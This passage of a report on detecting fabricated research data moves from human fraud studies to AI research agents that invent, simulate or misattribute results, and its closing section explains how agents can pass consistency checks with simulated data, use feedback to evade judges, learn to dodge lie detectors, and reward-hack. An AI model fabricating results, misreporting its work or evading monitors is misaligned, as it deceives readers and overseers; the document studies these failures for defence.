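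The first study used the anchoring effect, in which people's estimates drift towards a number they have just seen. The questions were about the distance from San Francisco to New York, the population of Chicago, the height of Mount Everest and the number of babies born each day in the United States. Of 1,000 psychologists invited by email, 39 invented results. Each made up means and SDs for men and women who had seen a high or a low number, with 25 people in every group. The results had to show an anchoring effect but no difference between the sexes, and the fabricators could check this in a spreadsheet. Each fabricator received a $30 gift card, and the three whose data were hardest to detect as fake could win another $50. The genuine results came from 36 laboratories in Many Labs, a large replication project.

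In the second study, 28 researchers, mostly at Dutch universities, invented data for the Stroop task, in which people name the colour a word appears in and are slower when the word spells a different colour. The fabricators had to supply a mean response time and an SD for each of 25 participants in both conditions. Another Many Labs project provided 21 genuine datasets.

The scores below are AUCs, with the fabricated datasets as the positive cases, so .5 is no better than guessing.

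| Test | Anchoring: 39 fabricated, 36 genuine | Stroop: 28 fabricated, 21 genuine |
|---|---|---|
| Main effect too large | About .75 | .98 |
| SDs too similar, comparing like with like | .76 or .83 | 1.00 |
| SDs too similar, all groups pooled | .26 or .54 | – |
| Non-significant p-values too high | .50 and .52 | – |
| Unusual correlations among means and SDs | – | .55 to .83 |
| First digits (Benford's law) | – | .02 to .55 |
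| Last digits | – | .38 to .51 |

(Where the anchoring column gives two scores for SDs, they come from two ways of measuring the spread.)

The digit tests did no better than chance, and the first-digit test often did much worse. Genuine response times fall in too narrow a range to follow Benford's law, and the invented ones fit it better. For mean response times, the first-digit test flagged every dataset in the study, genuine or invented. The fabricators also produced nearly uniform last digits, whether or not they had used a random number generator.

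The simplest test, which looks at effect size, did well because people who invent an effect tend to make it too large. The median anchoring effect, expressed as a correlation, was .89 in the fabricated results and .66 in the genuine ones. In the Stroop study, only three of the 28 fabricated effects fell within the range of the genuine ones. The test would be hard to use on an ordinary paper, though, because the published effects available for comparison are inflated even when the data are real, since journals prefer striking results.

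The results of the test for similar SDs depend heavily on its assumptions. Simonsohn assumed that the true SDs are equal, which makes no sense when some answers are in miles and others are numbers of births. With all 16 anchoring groups pooled, one version of the test flagged none of the 75 datasets at a threshold of .01 and the other flagged all of them. When Hartgerink and colleagues compared only groups that had answered the same question after seeing the same kind of number, the test flagged nine of the 39 fabricated datasets and none of the 36 genuine ones.

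The test's sensitivity was 23%. Its false positive rate is less certain. It flagged none of the 36 genuine datasets, but a test that wrongly flags 8% of genuine datasets would still have about a 5% chance of that result. If 2% of datasets were fabricated, the positive predictive value (the share of flagged datasets that are fabricated) would be 32% with a false positive rate of 1%, but only 6% with a rate of 8%.

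The perfect AUC score in the Stroop study means only that every fabricated dataset ranked above every genuine one. At the usual threshold of .05, the test would have flagged all 49 datasets, genuine and fabricated, so it was useful only because the genuine ones were there for comparison. Hartgerink and colleagues recommend always making such a comparison and advise against widespread, possibly automatic, use of these tests.

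The two experiments covered only two effects, and the volunteers had little at stake. Neither experiment used the rating scales that GRIM, GRIMMER and SPRITE require, so the results don't measure how well these tests, the most popular for impossible values, work.

### What spreadsheets revealed at Anaesthesia

Summary statistics may simply contain too little information to expose most fabrication. Carlisle, who is an editor of the journal Anaesthesia, examined the 526 randomised trials submitted to it between February 2017 and March 2020. For 153 of them he obtained a spreadsheet with the records of individual patients:

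| | Trials | False data | "Zombie" trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| With spreadsheet | 153 | 67 (44%) | 40 (26%) |
| Without spreadsheet | 373 | 6 (2%) | 3 (1%) |

Carlisle counted duplicated figures, repeated blocks of rows or columns, impossible values and incorrect calculations as false data, whether or not the authors knew about them. He called a trial a zombie if he thought the faults would have led to its retraction had they been found after publication.

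The trials with spreadsheets were not a random sample. Until March 2019, Carlisle asked for data only when something had made him suspicious, which happened with 16 of 314 trials. The journal then began asking for data from every trial by authors in seven countries that submitted many manuscripts: China, Egypt, India, Iran, Japan, South Korea and Turkey. If trials from these countries had more faults, they would raise the 44% regardless of how much the spreadsheets helped to reveal faults.

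His table of results by country lets us remove most of this selection. Among all trials from those seven countries, with or without a spreadsheet, he found false data in 12 of 184 (7%) before the change and in 50 of 126 (40%) afterwards. (The table's totals differ from his text by a trial or two.) The countries are the same in both periods, and his suspicions about particular trials no longer affect which trials are counted. Selection therefore explains little of the gap, unless the quality of submissions collapsed in the spring of 2019. But because of selection, we can infer little from the 44% about trials from other countries.

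The comparison can't show how many of the findings were correct. Carlisle judged the trials alone, knowing who had written them, and he says the classification is his opinion. The median spreadsheet had 4,559 cells, whereas a typical paper reports about ten baseline means and SDs. With more numbers to check, he could find more faults, but a sound trial was also more likely to contain an odd pattern, and he didn't test his methods on spreadsheets known to be genuine. Some findings hardly need such a test. For example, one research team explained the repeated sequences in its trial data by saying that a medical student had made the numbers up.

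Carlisle's own baseline test would have found few of the 73 trials with false data. It gave a probability below .01 for 12 of them and for 13 of the other 453 trials. If his verdicts are correct, the test had a sensitivity of 16%, a false positive rate of 3% and a PPV of 48%. These figures may overstate the test's accuracy, because low baseline probabilities had prompted most of the early requests for data.

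Occasionally the summary was enough to judge a trial without a spreadsheet. One such trial reported 32 counts of patients, such as 26 of 100 with no nausea, and every count was even. If odd and even counts were equally likely and independent, the chance of all 32 being even would be about 1 in 4 billion.

In *Risk of bias and problematic trials*, Bramley (2024) found that identifying a problematic trial often depends on individual patient data, which are frequently unavailable after publication. The problematic trials were all single-centre and tended to have fewer authors, but nothing else reliably distinguished them. For nine months from June 2023, Anaesthesia asked for patient data and analysis code from every randomised trial it sent to peer review, according to *Ask, and it shall be given you*. Requesting data for every trial avoids singling out countries or authors.

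### Excluding a trial without accusing anyone

Systematic reviewers can't wait for a misconduct verdict and don't need one, because they only have to decide whether to rely on a trial's numbers. *INSPECT-SR* presents a tool for this decision. It uses Cochrane's definition of a problematic study, one with "serious questions about the trustworthiness of the data or findings". This definition covers honest but critical errors as well as fraud.

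Cochrane's *New tool detects problematic trials before they distort evidence* describes 21 checks in four areas: notices published after the paper, such as retractions; the study's conduct and governance; its text and figures; and its results. Statistical consistency is therefore only one part of the assessment. A reviewer may have concerns about an unregistered trial even if its arithmetic is flawless.

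*Fortified Human Milk Compared with Unfortified Human Milk*, a review of trials in premature babies, reports "some concerns" about ten trials that gave no protocol or registration number and few details of how they allocated babies to groups. It separately states that there were no clear inconsistencies in the data or signs of manipulation, so a reader can see that the reviewers' doubts came from missing information rather than from the numbers.

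The checks can also raise unwarranted doubts about a trial. In *Assessing the feasibility and impact of clinical trial trustworthiness checks*, Wilkinson, Heal and colleagues (2025) tried out 72 candidate checks for the tool on trials from Cochrane reviews. Some were hard to apply, which may have made the assessors too sceptical. According to Cochrane's *Why systematic reviewers should lead the charge for research integrity*, a potentially problematic study should not contribute to a review's results, so unwarranted doubts can lead reviewers to exclude a sound trial. That discards evidence from real patients and, in a small review, can change the answer.

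When a published review includes a suspicious trial, Cochrane recommends alerting the journal that published the trial, so that its editors can investigate following guidance from the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE). It also encourages the review's authors to update it using INSPECT-SR or a similar tool.

Journals don't always act on the problems reported to them. Bolland, Avenell and Grey (2023), in *Responses to concerns raised about publications don’t address the concerns raised*, examined a research group's trials on musculoskeletal pain. They found baseline data that did not vary as randomisation would predict, and many p-values that differed from their own calculations. The journals addressed none of these concerns and planned no action on most of the trials, so readers will not learn about the concerns.

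Rejecting a paper also does not always keep false data out of print. At least 24 of the trials in which Carlisle found false data were later published, mostly in other journals. Confidentiality rules had prevented Anaesthesia from warning other editors before publication.

### Wording a finding

Checkers can protect themselves and the authors by stating what they calculated and what they assumed:

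| Finding | Supported by the evidence | Unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| Three means fail GRIM | "If these were single whole-number ratings from 20 people, the means cannot be correct. All three are possible for 19 people." | "The authors made up the means." |
| A combined baseline probability of .006 | "Groups this similar would occur in about six of 1,000 properly randomised trials, if the variables were independent." | "The trial is 99.4% likely to be fake." |
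| No numbers suitable for testing | "We could not test this paper." | "The paper passed." |

The mistake in the middle row is to confuse the probability of the data in a sound trial with the probability that the trial is sound, which also depends on the base rate of sound trials.

*Accuracy and distribution of baseline categorical variables and p-values* recommends judging a publication's reliability separately from its authors' conduct. Outsiders can assess reliability from the publication, but only an investigation can establish why something went wrong. Readers mainly need to know whether they can trust the results, so a correction or warning doesn't have to wait until someone establishes a motive.

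Careful wording often gets lost when other people repeat a finding. The Pharmaceutical Journal covered Carlisle's survey of 5,087 trials under the headline *Data in dozens of clinical trials may have been ‘deliberately falsified’*. That was the most serious explanation, but the survey had also listed innocent ones. The *TRACT checklist* paper misreports his later work, stating that 44% of the trials submitted to Anaesthesia were based on false data and that 26% were entirely fabricated. The 44% applies only to trials with spreadsheets, and the figure for all submissions was 14%. Carlisle called the 26% "zombie" trials, a term he used for incompetence as well as lying, so they were not necessarily entirely fabricated.

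Nobody knows how often such suspicions fall on honest researchers, because there is no register of false accusations. An investigation can last more than a year, and a public comment stays attached to a paper even if the authors later produce the data. One suspicion can also lead to another. Carlisle writes that he is less inclined to believe a trial if its authors have previously submitted a zombie, and he asks whether his approach magnified any bias he had against submissions from China and Egypt. Relying on earlier verdicts is reasonable if they were right, but after a wrong one, the authors' next paper will face a stricter reader and more tests, and will probably collect more flags. A second checker who doesn't know the authors' names, their country or the first checker's verdict can help to prevent this before anyone writes to the authors' employer.

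## Screening AI-written papers without logs

A research agent is an AI system that plans and runs experiments and writes a paper about them. Its programs save result files and logs (records of what each program did), which usually show where the numbers in the paper came from. Readers often get only the paper, so how much they can check depends on how a wrong number got into it.

### Four kinds of fault

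Suppose an agent reports that a new method answered 84.3% of 198 test questions correctly. The arithmetic is fine, since 167 right answers give 84.34%. The number could still be wrong in at least four ways:

| Fault | What the agent did | Tests that could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Invented result | Wrote 84.3% into the text without running anything | Most tests, if the paper contains enough related numbers |
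| Simulated data | Had a program generate made-up answers or scores, then calculated 84.3% from them | Granularity tests, if the program generated scores instead of answers |
| Misattributed result | Took 84.3% from a different method, dataset or run | Recalculated gains and averages, comparisons between parts of the paper |
| Faulty evaluation | Measured 84.3%, but after training the method on some of the test questions | Almost none |

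Invented results are the easiest to detect because nothing makes them agree with each other. If an agent invents five one-decimal percentages for single runs on 198 questions, each has about an 80% chance of failing because no whole number of correct answers rounds to it. The chance that all five pass is about 1 in 3,300. With 10,000 questions, all five would pass. The numbers will also agree better if the agent invents only the main scores and uses a program to calculate the gains, averages and p-values from them.

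Whether consistency tests can detect simulated data depends on what the program generated. If it generated a right or wrong answer to every question, all the scores calculated from those answers will be consistent, just as they are when a person invents individual ratings. But if it drew each run's accuracy directly from a bell curve, the accuracy may not correspond to a whole number of right answers. For example, an accuracy of .8431 is impossible on 198 questions, because 166 right answers give .8384 and 167 give .8434. Only about 2% of random four-decimal accuracies would pass this check. Simonsohn's test for overly similar SDs is unlikely to help in either case, since random draws vary as much as chance predicts.

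A misattributed result comes from a real experiment and satisfies all of that experiment's constraints, so it fails a test only if it breaks a constraint that applies where it is reported. Suppose the agent reports the accuracy of one run as the average of three. GRIM cannot detect this, because any accuracy possible for one run is also possible for the average of three. If the agent instead reports the average of three runs on 198 questions as the accuracy of a single run, two-thirds of the possible averages would fail GRIM.

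A screener can also catch errors by checking whether related numbers in the same table agree. In the earlier example, accuracy rises from 71.3% to 74.8%, a gain of 3.5 points. If the agent mistakenly replaces the 74.8% with 73.9% from another run, the reported gain no longer matches. But if a program calculates the gain after the mistake, the table will show 2.6 points and the numbers will agree.

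Faulty evaluations mostly pass consistency tests because the numbers are real and describe the run they came from. The preterm-birth scores were an exception because artificial cases had changed the make-up of the test set. Picking the best of many runs also leaves the reported numbers consistent. If 20 versions of a method are equally good and their scores vary by chance with an SD of 1 point, the best one will typically score about 1.9 points above the average. If an agent reports only that version, no consistency test will detect that the apparent improvement is due to chance.

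### How often agents fail an integrity check

*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) had nine agents write follow-ups to 15 scientific papers in fields such as quantum computing and plasma physics. For each paper, one of its authors proposed an unpublished direction and listed the conditions a good follow-up had to meet. The agents had the original code and data, internet access and no time limit. A language model, GPT-6-Astra, then judged each finished paper by comparing it with the agent's code and logs.

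Only 21 of the 135 submissions passed the integrity check. GPT-6-Astra wrote 11 of them, GPT-5.6-Sol wrote six and Claude Opus 5.5 wrote four. The other six agents failed on all 15 problems. The most common reasons for failure were claims of work the agent had not done, mismatches between the paper and the code, and numbers that contradicted the records.

The pass rate is low partly because a submission had to satisfy every integrity criterion, about 18 on average. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, went through the judge's verdicts one criterion at a time and found 469 failures among 2,376, or 20%. The failure rates differed widely between types of criteria:

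| Criterion | Share that failed |
|---|---|
| The code matches the method in the paper | 52% |
| Reported numbers trace back to recorded results | 38% |
| The paper discloses what the agent held fixed | 32% |
| Claims about what the agent ran are true | 26% |
| The comparison with older methods is honest | 8% |
| The agent did not report selectively | 5% |
| The code contains no results typed in by hand | 1% |

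One paper claimed 400 rounds of training, but the logs show 320. Another claimed ten seeds when the agent had run nine. A reader without logs might catch the second kind of error if the scores were accuracies on a small test. With 50 questions, the average accuracy over ten runs changes in steps of 0.2 percentage points, so to one decimal place it must end in an even digit. The average over nine runs would end in an odd digit four times out of nine. But most of the 15 problems produce continuous quantities, such as energies and approximation errors, whose averages don't change in steps large enough to check.

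The 21 passes also depend on the judge, which was the same model as the most successful agent. Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of the submissions with the same criteria. It passed 12, whereas the official judge had passed six. Both judges rated OpenAI's agents highest, Anthropic's next and the openly available models last. This makes the ranking of the three groups more believable than the pass rate, though 30 submissions are too few to settle either.

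The low rate for selective reporting may be an underestimate. Alfaqeeh and colleagues cite InnovationEval, a study by Owen in which agents trained many nearly identical versions of a method and submitted the best result for each dataset. The agents mentioned this only in passing or not at all, and little of the claimed improvement remained once Owen removed selection that went beyond the task.

### Are the unsupported numbers invented?

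*MLR-Bench* (Chen, Xiong and colleagues, 2025), an earlier benchmark, reported that coding agents produced "fabricated or invalidated experimental results" in about 80% of cases. The experiments used Claude Code with Claude 3.7 Sonnet on ten machine-learning tasks. When a program failed to run, the agent often made up results or presented unverified ones. The 80% includes invalid results as well as invented ones, and it describes an agent from early 2025.

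Alfaqeeh and colleagues tried to separate invention from misattribution in the newer papers. They took 256 numbers from 18 submissions to *Into the Unknown* and looked for each one in the agent's result files. Two of the researchers did the labelling, and they agreed on 94% of the 48 numbers that both of them labelled. The 256 numbers fell into four groups:

- 158 were traceable, meaning that a file gave this value for the quantity the paper described.
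- 47 occurred in the files only as something else, such as the result of a different run.
- Six did not occur in the files as a result at all.
- 45 were settings or extraction errors instead of results.

Of the 53 unsupported numbers, 47 were present in the agent's files. Alfaqeeh and colleagues had deliberately included many numbers that were easy to trace, and after correcting for this they estimated the share at 81%. One paper reported the old method's fidelity (a measure of how closely two quantum states agree) of 0.9992 as the new method's. Others reported a standard deviation from a different experiment as an error rate, or one seed's result as the average of three.

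The 81% probably overstates how well the labels separate the two faults. The files contain so many numbers that a wrong value will usually match one of them by coincidence. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues shifted reported values by seven units in the last decimal place, about 87% of the altered values also appeared somewhere in the files, or 72% when they ignored bulk data. An invented number could therefore easily end up among the 47. For example, one "CNOT overhead multiplier" of 1.57 matched only a step's running time of 1.57 seconds.

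Coincidence is unlikely to explain matches where the value belongs to a closely related result, as with the fidelity of 0.9992. Alfaqeeh and colleagues write that only a few of the numbers matched unrelated lines, but they don't give a count for each pattern. Misattribution is clearly common in these papers, though "four in five" is too precise. The six missing numbers weren't necessarily invented, since some came from earlier literature and the agent may have calculated others without saving them.

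The two studies' figures of about 80% also measure different things. Chen and colleagues counted cases with invented or invalid results. Alfaqeeh and colleagues found that most of the numbers they labelled were supported, and their figure is the share of the unsupported ones that exist elsewhere in the files.

The labels also don't reveal simulated data or faulty evaluations. A saved score is traceable even if the agent simulated its data or trained the method on the test cases. The judge looked for leaked test data and rarely found any, but it remains unclear how often agents simulate data that they should have measured.

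### Detecting invented tables

None of these studies ran statcheck or GRIM on the agents' papers, so they don't show how many faults the two tests would find. *TAB-AUDIT* (Huang, Peng and Qu, 2026) also leaves the tests out, on the grounds that they were not designed for papers written entirely by a language model. That is a weak reason, because a mean can be mathematically impossible whoever wrote the paper. A better reason is that *TAB-AUDIT* covers papers about language technology, which, like other machine-learning papers, give the two tests little to check.

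Huang and colleagues instead trained a detector that uses only a paper's tables. Their collection has 1,215 recent papers by people and 1,173 that language models wrote without running any experiments. GPT-4o wrote 976 of the invented papers, using the abstracts of real papers to make the topics and comparisons look realistic. GPT-5.2 wrote the other 197, which they held out to test whether the detector also worked on a newer model.

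People find these tables hard to judge. Three doctoral students in computer science tried to tell 25 real tables from 25 invented ones, and their AUC was 0.66, where guessing gives 0.5. This figure is rough because there were so few readers and tables.

The detector's main idea is that a language model can easily imitate a table's labels but not the numbers that real experiments produce. An older model, GPT-2, scores each table twice, first with the numbers hidden and then with only the digits. Each score is a perplexity, which is high when the model predicts the text poorly. The mismatch is the difference between the two:

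mismatch = perplexity of the digits − perplexity of the labels

Huang and colleagues then put this difference on a logarithmic scale to reduce the influence of extreme values. An invented table tends to have ordinary labels, such as the names of well-known datasets, with digits that are unusual for a table of that kind. Comparing the two parts of one table also removes some of the effect of its topic, since rare names would raise the perplexity of any table on that subject.

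Invented tables are also too regular:

| Average per table | Papers by people | Papers by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Rows where one number is the difference between two others | 50% | 24% |
| Numbers equal to the table's most common value | 11% | 20% |
| Columns that only rise or only fall | 19% | 42% |
| Decimal places | 1.6 | 1.0 |

In real experiments, a better method often does worse on one or two datasets, while invented tables more often show steady progress from row to row. But the first three differences could also arise if the invented tables were smaller. Three different numbers in random order have a 1 in 3 chance of only rising or only falling, while six have less than a 1 in 300 chance. Similarly, the most common value makes up at least a sixth of a table with six numbers, but it can be as little as a twentieth of a table with 20.

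A simple version of the detector that used only the shape of the tables, such as the number of rows and columns, had an AUC of .963. The mismatch on its own had an AUC between .64 and .79, depending on the language model that calculated it. Because GPT-4o wrote its papers to a fixed template, the detector may partly have learned to recognise the template. But it didn't rely on shape alone, since a version that used only patterns in the numbers reached .950.

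### What a flag from the detector is worth

The full detector combines all of these features and takes the median over a paper's tables. Huang and colleagues set the threshold to flag 5% of human papers, and the actual rate on new human papers was 5.4%. The following table applies their results to 10,000 papers of which 5% are fabricated, using the calculation of predictive value from the discussion of failed tests:

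| | Fakes by GPT-4o | Fakes by GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | .987 | .883 |
| Sensitivity | 93.3% | 21.8% |
| Flagged among 500 fabricated papers | 467 | 109 |
| Flagged among 9,500 sound papers | 513 | 513 |
| Positive predictive value | 48% | 18% |

Even on the model the detector was trained on, about half of its flags would be wrong. On GPT-5.2, it would miss nearly four in five fabricated papers, and more than four in five flags would be false alarms. As in the Stroop study, a high AUC does not guarantee good results at a fixed threshold. GPT-5.2 is also older than several of the models Lee and colleagues tested, so the detector's sensitivity to current models could be even lower.

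The false positive rate is uncertain too. Huang and colleagues set the threshold with only 51 human papers, so two or three of them determined it. In a smaller experiment with simpler detectors, thresholds meant to give a 5% false positive rate gave rates as high as 17%. But when they ran the full detector on 1,469 papers from a leading conference on language technology, it flagged 17, or 1.2%. A false positive rate of 1.2% would raise the predictive values in the table to about 80% and 50%. A screener would have to measure the rate on papers like the ones being screened.

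A more basic problem is that every AI-written paper in the collection is fabricated, so the detector may have learned to recognise tables written by a language model, whether or not the results are real. Suppose the 10,000 papers also include 2,000 honest ones that agents wrote after running the experiments. If the detector flags these as often as the fakes by GPT-4o, it will raise about 1,870 additional false alarms, and the predictive value will drop from 48% to 17%. If it flags them only as often as papers by people, the value will stay at 48%. We can't tell from the study which is closer to the truth.

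Its use of the median also means it would probably miss an agent that invents one table and fills four others with real results, because a single odd table hardly moves the median.

Papers with real experiments can also look recognisably AI-written. *Science or Slop?* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) paired 390 AI-written papers with human ones on the same kind of problem. At least 143 of the AI papers came from FARS, a system that runs its own experiments. The study measured the papers' coherence rather than whether their numbers were right, using features such as how much later sections repeat earlier ones and whether the paper shows any concrete example. These measures identified the AI paper in 85.9% of pairs, compared with 68.7% for Binoculars, a detector of machine-written text.

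That is impressive as a test of authorship, but it gives little information about whether a paper's results are sound. The comparison also favours the measures, because all the human papers had been accepted at leading venues. Oh and colleagues found that the same measures separate accepted from rejected conference papers, so they must partly reflect quality. But how well a paper is organised or polished does not determine whether it reports its results correctly.

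### A screening order

For a single paper without logs, it makes sense to begin with checks that give definite answers and leave those that depend on a comparison with other papers until last:

1. **List what is testable.** The screener notes the size of each test set, the number of runs and the way the authors averaged the scores, then counts how many numbers each test can cover. A physics paper with only continuous measurements may have none, in which case it counts as untested.
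2. **Look for impossible values.** These include accuracies that don't match a whole number of right answers, scores that no confusion matrix can produce, and p-values that don't fit their test statistics. They are most likely to expose results that the agent typed in.
3. **Recalculate and compare.** Gains and averages should follow from the numbers in the table, and a result should be the same in the abstract, the text, the tables and the captions. This is the best chance of finding a misattributed number, which will often be correct in one place and wrong in another.
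4. **Check whether the described work fits together.** Four methods, six datasets and ten seeds require 240 runs. At three hours each, they take 720 hours, so they can't all have run one after another on a single machine within a week.
5. **Compare the results with earlier papers.** If an older method scores ten points less than its inventors reported on the same dataset, the agent may have run it badly or copied the wrong number. A new method that solves a hard problem almost perfectly may have had access to the test cases.
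6. **Look for odd patterns.** Identical values in different rows, nearly equal SDs, columns that always rise and uneven last digits are reasons to ask questions. Each needs a comparison with genuine tables of similar size.

The first four steps require only the paper, and the fifth may reveal a faulty evaluation that would otherwise stay hidden. A detector like TAB-AUDIT could help decide which papers in a large collection to examine first. Its score shouldn't count as a failed test, because it doesn't identify a particular number that the authors could explain or correct.

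### What to ask authors for

Many of these checks fail for lack of information that authors could easily provide:

| Request | What it allows a screener to check |
|---|---|
| Test-set and class sizes, number of runs, averaging method | Whether the reported scores are possible |
| Counts of right answers, or more decimals | The same for larger test sets |
| The score of every run, including discarded ones | Averages, SDs and whether the agent picked the best run |
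| The method's answer to every test question | All scores calculated from those answers |
| The result file behind each table | Whether each number belongs to the experiment named |
| Code and the source of the data | Simulated data and leaks from the test set |
| A run with shuffled labels | Whether the evaluation rewards a method that has learned nothing |

An extra decimal costs the authors nothing. With 10,000 questions, a third decimal would make 90% of random percentages impossible.

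Shuffling the labels matches answers to questions at random, so there is nothing left to learn. In a sound evaluation, the model should then score no better than guessing. *Phantom Evidence* (Kamitani and Shirakawa, 2026) gives the reason for such controls: a convincing result is evidence only if it would rarely appear when the claim is false. The random data in the preterm-birth study served the same purpose.

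With result files, a screener can trace individual numbers as well as check their consistency. Searching the files for a value isn't enough, because 87% of deliberately wrong numbers also had a match. Alfaqeeh and colleagues wrote a program that also compares the words around the number with the labels in the file. In one paper, the program accepted an entropy of 0.8749 because it matched an entry called "half_chain_entropy_bits" with the value 0.87487. In another, an encoder's reported result of 0.1000 matched 24 entries, but the program didn't accept it because the best match was a setting.

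According to the human labels, 78 of the 85 numbers the program accepted were traceable. But the program found only about a third of all traceable numbers, and most of the numbers it did not accept were also traceable, so a number without a match needs a human check. A language model given the same evidence found nearly all the traceable numbers, but it also accepted 19 of the 47 that the researchers had labelled as coming from the wrong source.

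Asking for everything the agent saved can produce files that are too large to process. The program failed on 33 of the 135 submissions, nearly all for this reason. A small, clearly labeled file for each table, with the name of the run, is more useful. Alfaqeeh and colleagues also recommend having a program insert the numbers into the paper directly from such files, which they expect would prevent most of the misattribution they found. The files can still contain simulated data, so someone has to rerun the code on data from the original source to rule that out.

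## What happens when an agent is optimized against the tests

The developers of a research agent could run all of these checks on its papers and use the outcomes to improve it. They might train the agent with a reward for each paper that passes, have it write several drafts and submit one that passes, or send back the failed checks and ask for a revision. Each method optimizes against the checks, which makes a paper more likely to pass whether or not its reported results are real.

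An agent that can choose among even a few drafts is much more likely to get a faulty one past a test. If the test catches 80% of faulty drafts, a single faulty draft has a 20% chance of passing. With ten independent faulty drafts, the chance that at least one passes is 89%.

### Why computed numbers pass

If a program calculated a paper's numbers from a dataset, that dataset proves the numbers are possible, whether the data came from real participants or a random number generator. As long as the program calculates and rounds correctly and the paper accurately reports the dataset's size and scale, the means will pass GRIM, the SDs will pass GRIMMER, the p-values will match their test statistics, and a complete search like CLOSURE will include the dataset among its solutions.

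More tests of this kind will catch more typing errors and more numbers that an agent made up one by one. Numbers computed from simulated data will still pass, however many tests are added, because they are consistent with each other and the tests check only for that.

In a related argument about scientific data written by language models, *The Novelty Horizon H_N* (2026) contends that a dataset's statistical properties cannot show that it came from a real measurement, because too many other datasets share them. It proposes checking the data against the physics of the measurement instead. This rules out many more datasets, but a simulation that follows the same physics would still pass.

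Tests for implausible values are harder to satisfy because the numbers also have to vary as they would by chance. But the tester chooses the model of that variation, and data simulated from the model fail only at the nominal rate. Genuine data that don't follow the model can fail far more often, as skewed trials did in Barnett's simulations. A simulated trial that matches the tester's assumptions can therefore look more authentic than a real one.

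### Three ways to pass more often

An agent rewarded for passing could learn to report its results accurately, to print fewer testable numbers, or to produce consistent fictions:

| What the agent does | Why the paper passes | Main cost to the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Runs the experiments and reports them correctly | The numbers come from real data | The experiments, including the unsuccessful ones |
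| Leaves out sample sizes, SDs or test statistics | There is little to test | A less informative paper |
| Calculates the results from simulated data | The numbers come from one consistent dataset | A little computing time and the risk of discovery |

An agent that invents statistics carelessly can still pass the tests by leaving numbers out. Two random means for groups of 28 people both pass GRIM about 8% of the time, but a paper that reports no means always passes.

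The choice between real and simulated data depends mostly on how much more effort the real data takes. The difference is small if an experiment takes a few minutes on one computer, and enormous for a clinical trial. It also grows if the agent is rewarded only for positive results, because most ideas fail when tested on real data, while a simulation can produce a positive result at the first attempt. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025) describes a system whose developers tried about ten ideas for each one that worked, and cites another project in which 21 of roughly 5,000 ideas succeeded, or about one in 240.

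Honest work is the cheaper option if

chance of discovery × penalty > cost of an honest result − cost of a simulation

Suppose an experiment takes three hours of computing, one idea in ten works, and simulating a result takes almost no time. An honest positive result then requires 30 hours on average. If a simulated result has a 5% chance of being discovered, the penalty must be worth more than 600 hours to the agent to deter simulation. If developers rewarded a sound negative result just as highly, the agent would need only one experiment, and a penalty worth 60 hours would be enough.

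### Training for honesty or evasion

An agent in training doesn't work out these trade-offs in advance. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour earned a high reward, so the outcome also depends on what the agent tries. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) studied a similar problem with a small language model that answered questions truthfully or deceptively. The model received 2 points for a lie that the detector missed, 1 for a true answer and −1 for a lie that the detector caught.

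If the detector catches a share *s* of all lies, a model that lies indiscriminately earns an average of 2(1 − *s*) − *s* = 2 − 3*s* points. This is more than the 1 point for honesty only if *s* is below a third. Yet the models became overwhelmingly deceptive with detectors that caught up to about 70% of lies, because they learned which lies the detector missed. In one comparison, a model lied in 8% of its answers after training with a detector that caught 95% of lies, and in 93% after training with one that caught 57%.

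A strong penalty for drifting from the original model also favoured honesty, as did learning from a fixed set of answers instead of the model's own attempts. With fixed answers, fewer than 25% of responses were deceptive for realistic detectors.

The detector read the model's internal activity rather than a paper, so these thresholds don't carry over to forensic tests, but the problem of selective evasion does. GRIM may catch nearly every table of means that an agent types in, yet it catches none that the agent computes from simulated ratings. GRIM therefore gives little protection once the agent has tried simulating the ratings.

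Optimization also changes what a pass is worth. Suppose 100 of 1,000 papers are faulty, and the tests wrongly flag 5% of the sound ones:

| Faulty papers caught | Faulty papers that pass | Sound papers that pass | Share of passing papers that are faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20 | 855 | 2.3% |
| 20% | 80 | 855 | 8.6% |
| 5% | 95 | 855 | 10.0% |
| 1% | 99 | 855 | 10.4% |

In the third row, a pass carries no information, because 10% of the papers that pass are faulty, the same share as among all papers. In the last row, a paper that passes is slightly more likely to be faulty than one chosen at random. This could happen if agents calculate their fabricated results with software while honest authors still make typing errors.

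### How much feedback gives away

Suppose an agent invents 20 independent means for groups of 28 people and chooses the decimals at random. Each mean has a 28% chance of passing GRIM, so the chance that all 20 pass is 0.28²⁰, or about 10⁻¹¹. If the agent can try again, the number of attempts it needs depends on what it learns from each rejection:

| Feedback after each submission | Submissions needed on average |
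|---|---|
| Whether the whole table passed | About 110 billion |
| How many means failed | About 60, changing one mean at a time |
| Which means failed | About 11, replacing every failed mean |

If the agent is told which means pass, it keeps those and replaces the rest. Each mean takes an average of 1/0.28, or about 3.6, tries, so all 20 take about 71. These fit into 11 submissions because the agent can replace several means at once. A count of failures is nearly as informative, since the agent can change one mean and see whether the count goes up or down.

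An agent that knows the GRIM formula can check the means itself, so it doesn't need feedback. Withholding verdicts therefore matters most for tests whose rules the agent doesn't know.

Experiments with research agents show a smaller but still substantial effect. In *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026) told agents to exploit flaws in how their work was scored and to avoid detection by a panel of language models. For each of 79 combinations of model and task, the agents had up to five attempts under each form of feedback. They evaded the panel in 40.5% of cases when they received its decision, its reasons and their earlier attempts, and in 20.3% when they learned only that it had rejected their previous attempt. The lower figure is roughly what five independent attempts, each with a 4% chance of success, would produce. The experiment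 doesn't show which part of the detailed feedback made the difference.

Even without being told to, agents also exploit scoring to earn the reward without doing the intended work, which is called reward hacking. When the instructions neither requested nor prohibited it, 17 models did it in 30.5% of open-ended research tasks and 2.9% of narrower programming tasks. Other studies find it less often. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), a monitor flagged 39 of 1,601 runs (2.4%) for cheating, and none of the confirmed attempts became a reported method. The tasks and definitions differ too much for a direct comparison.

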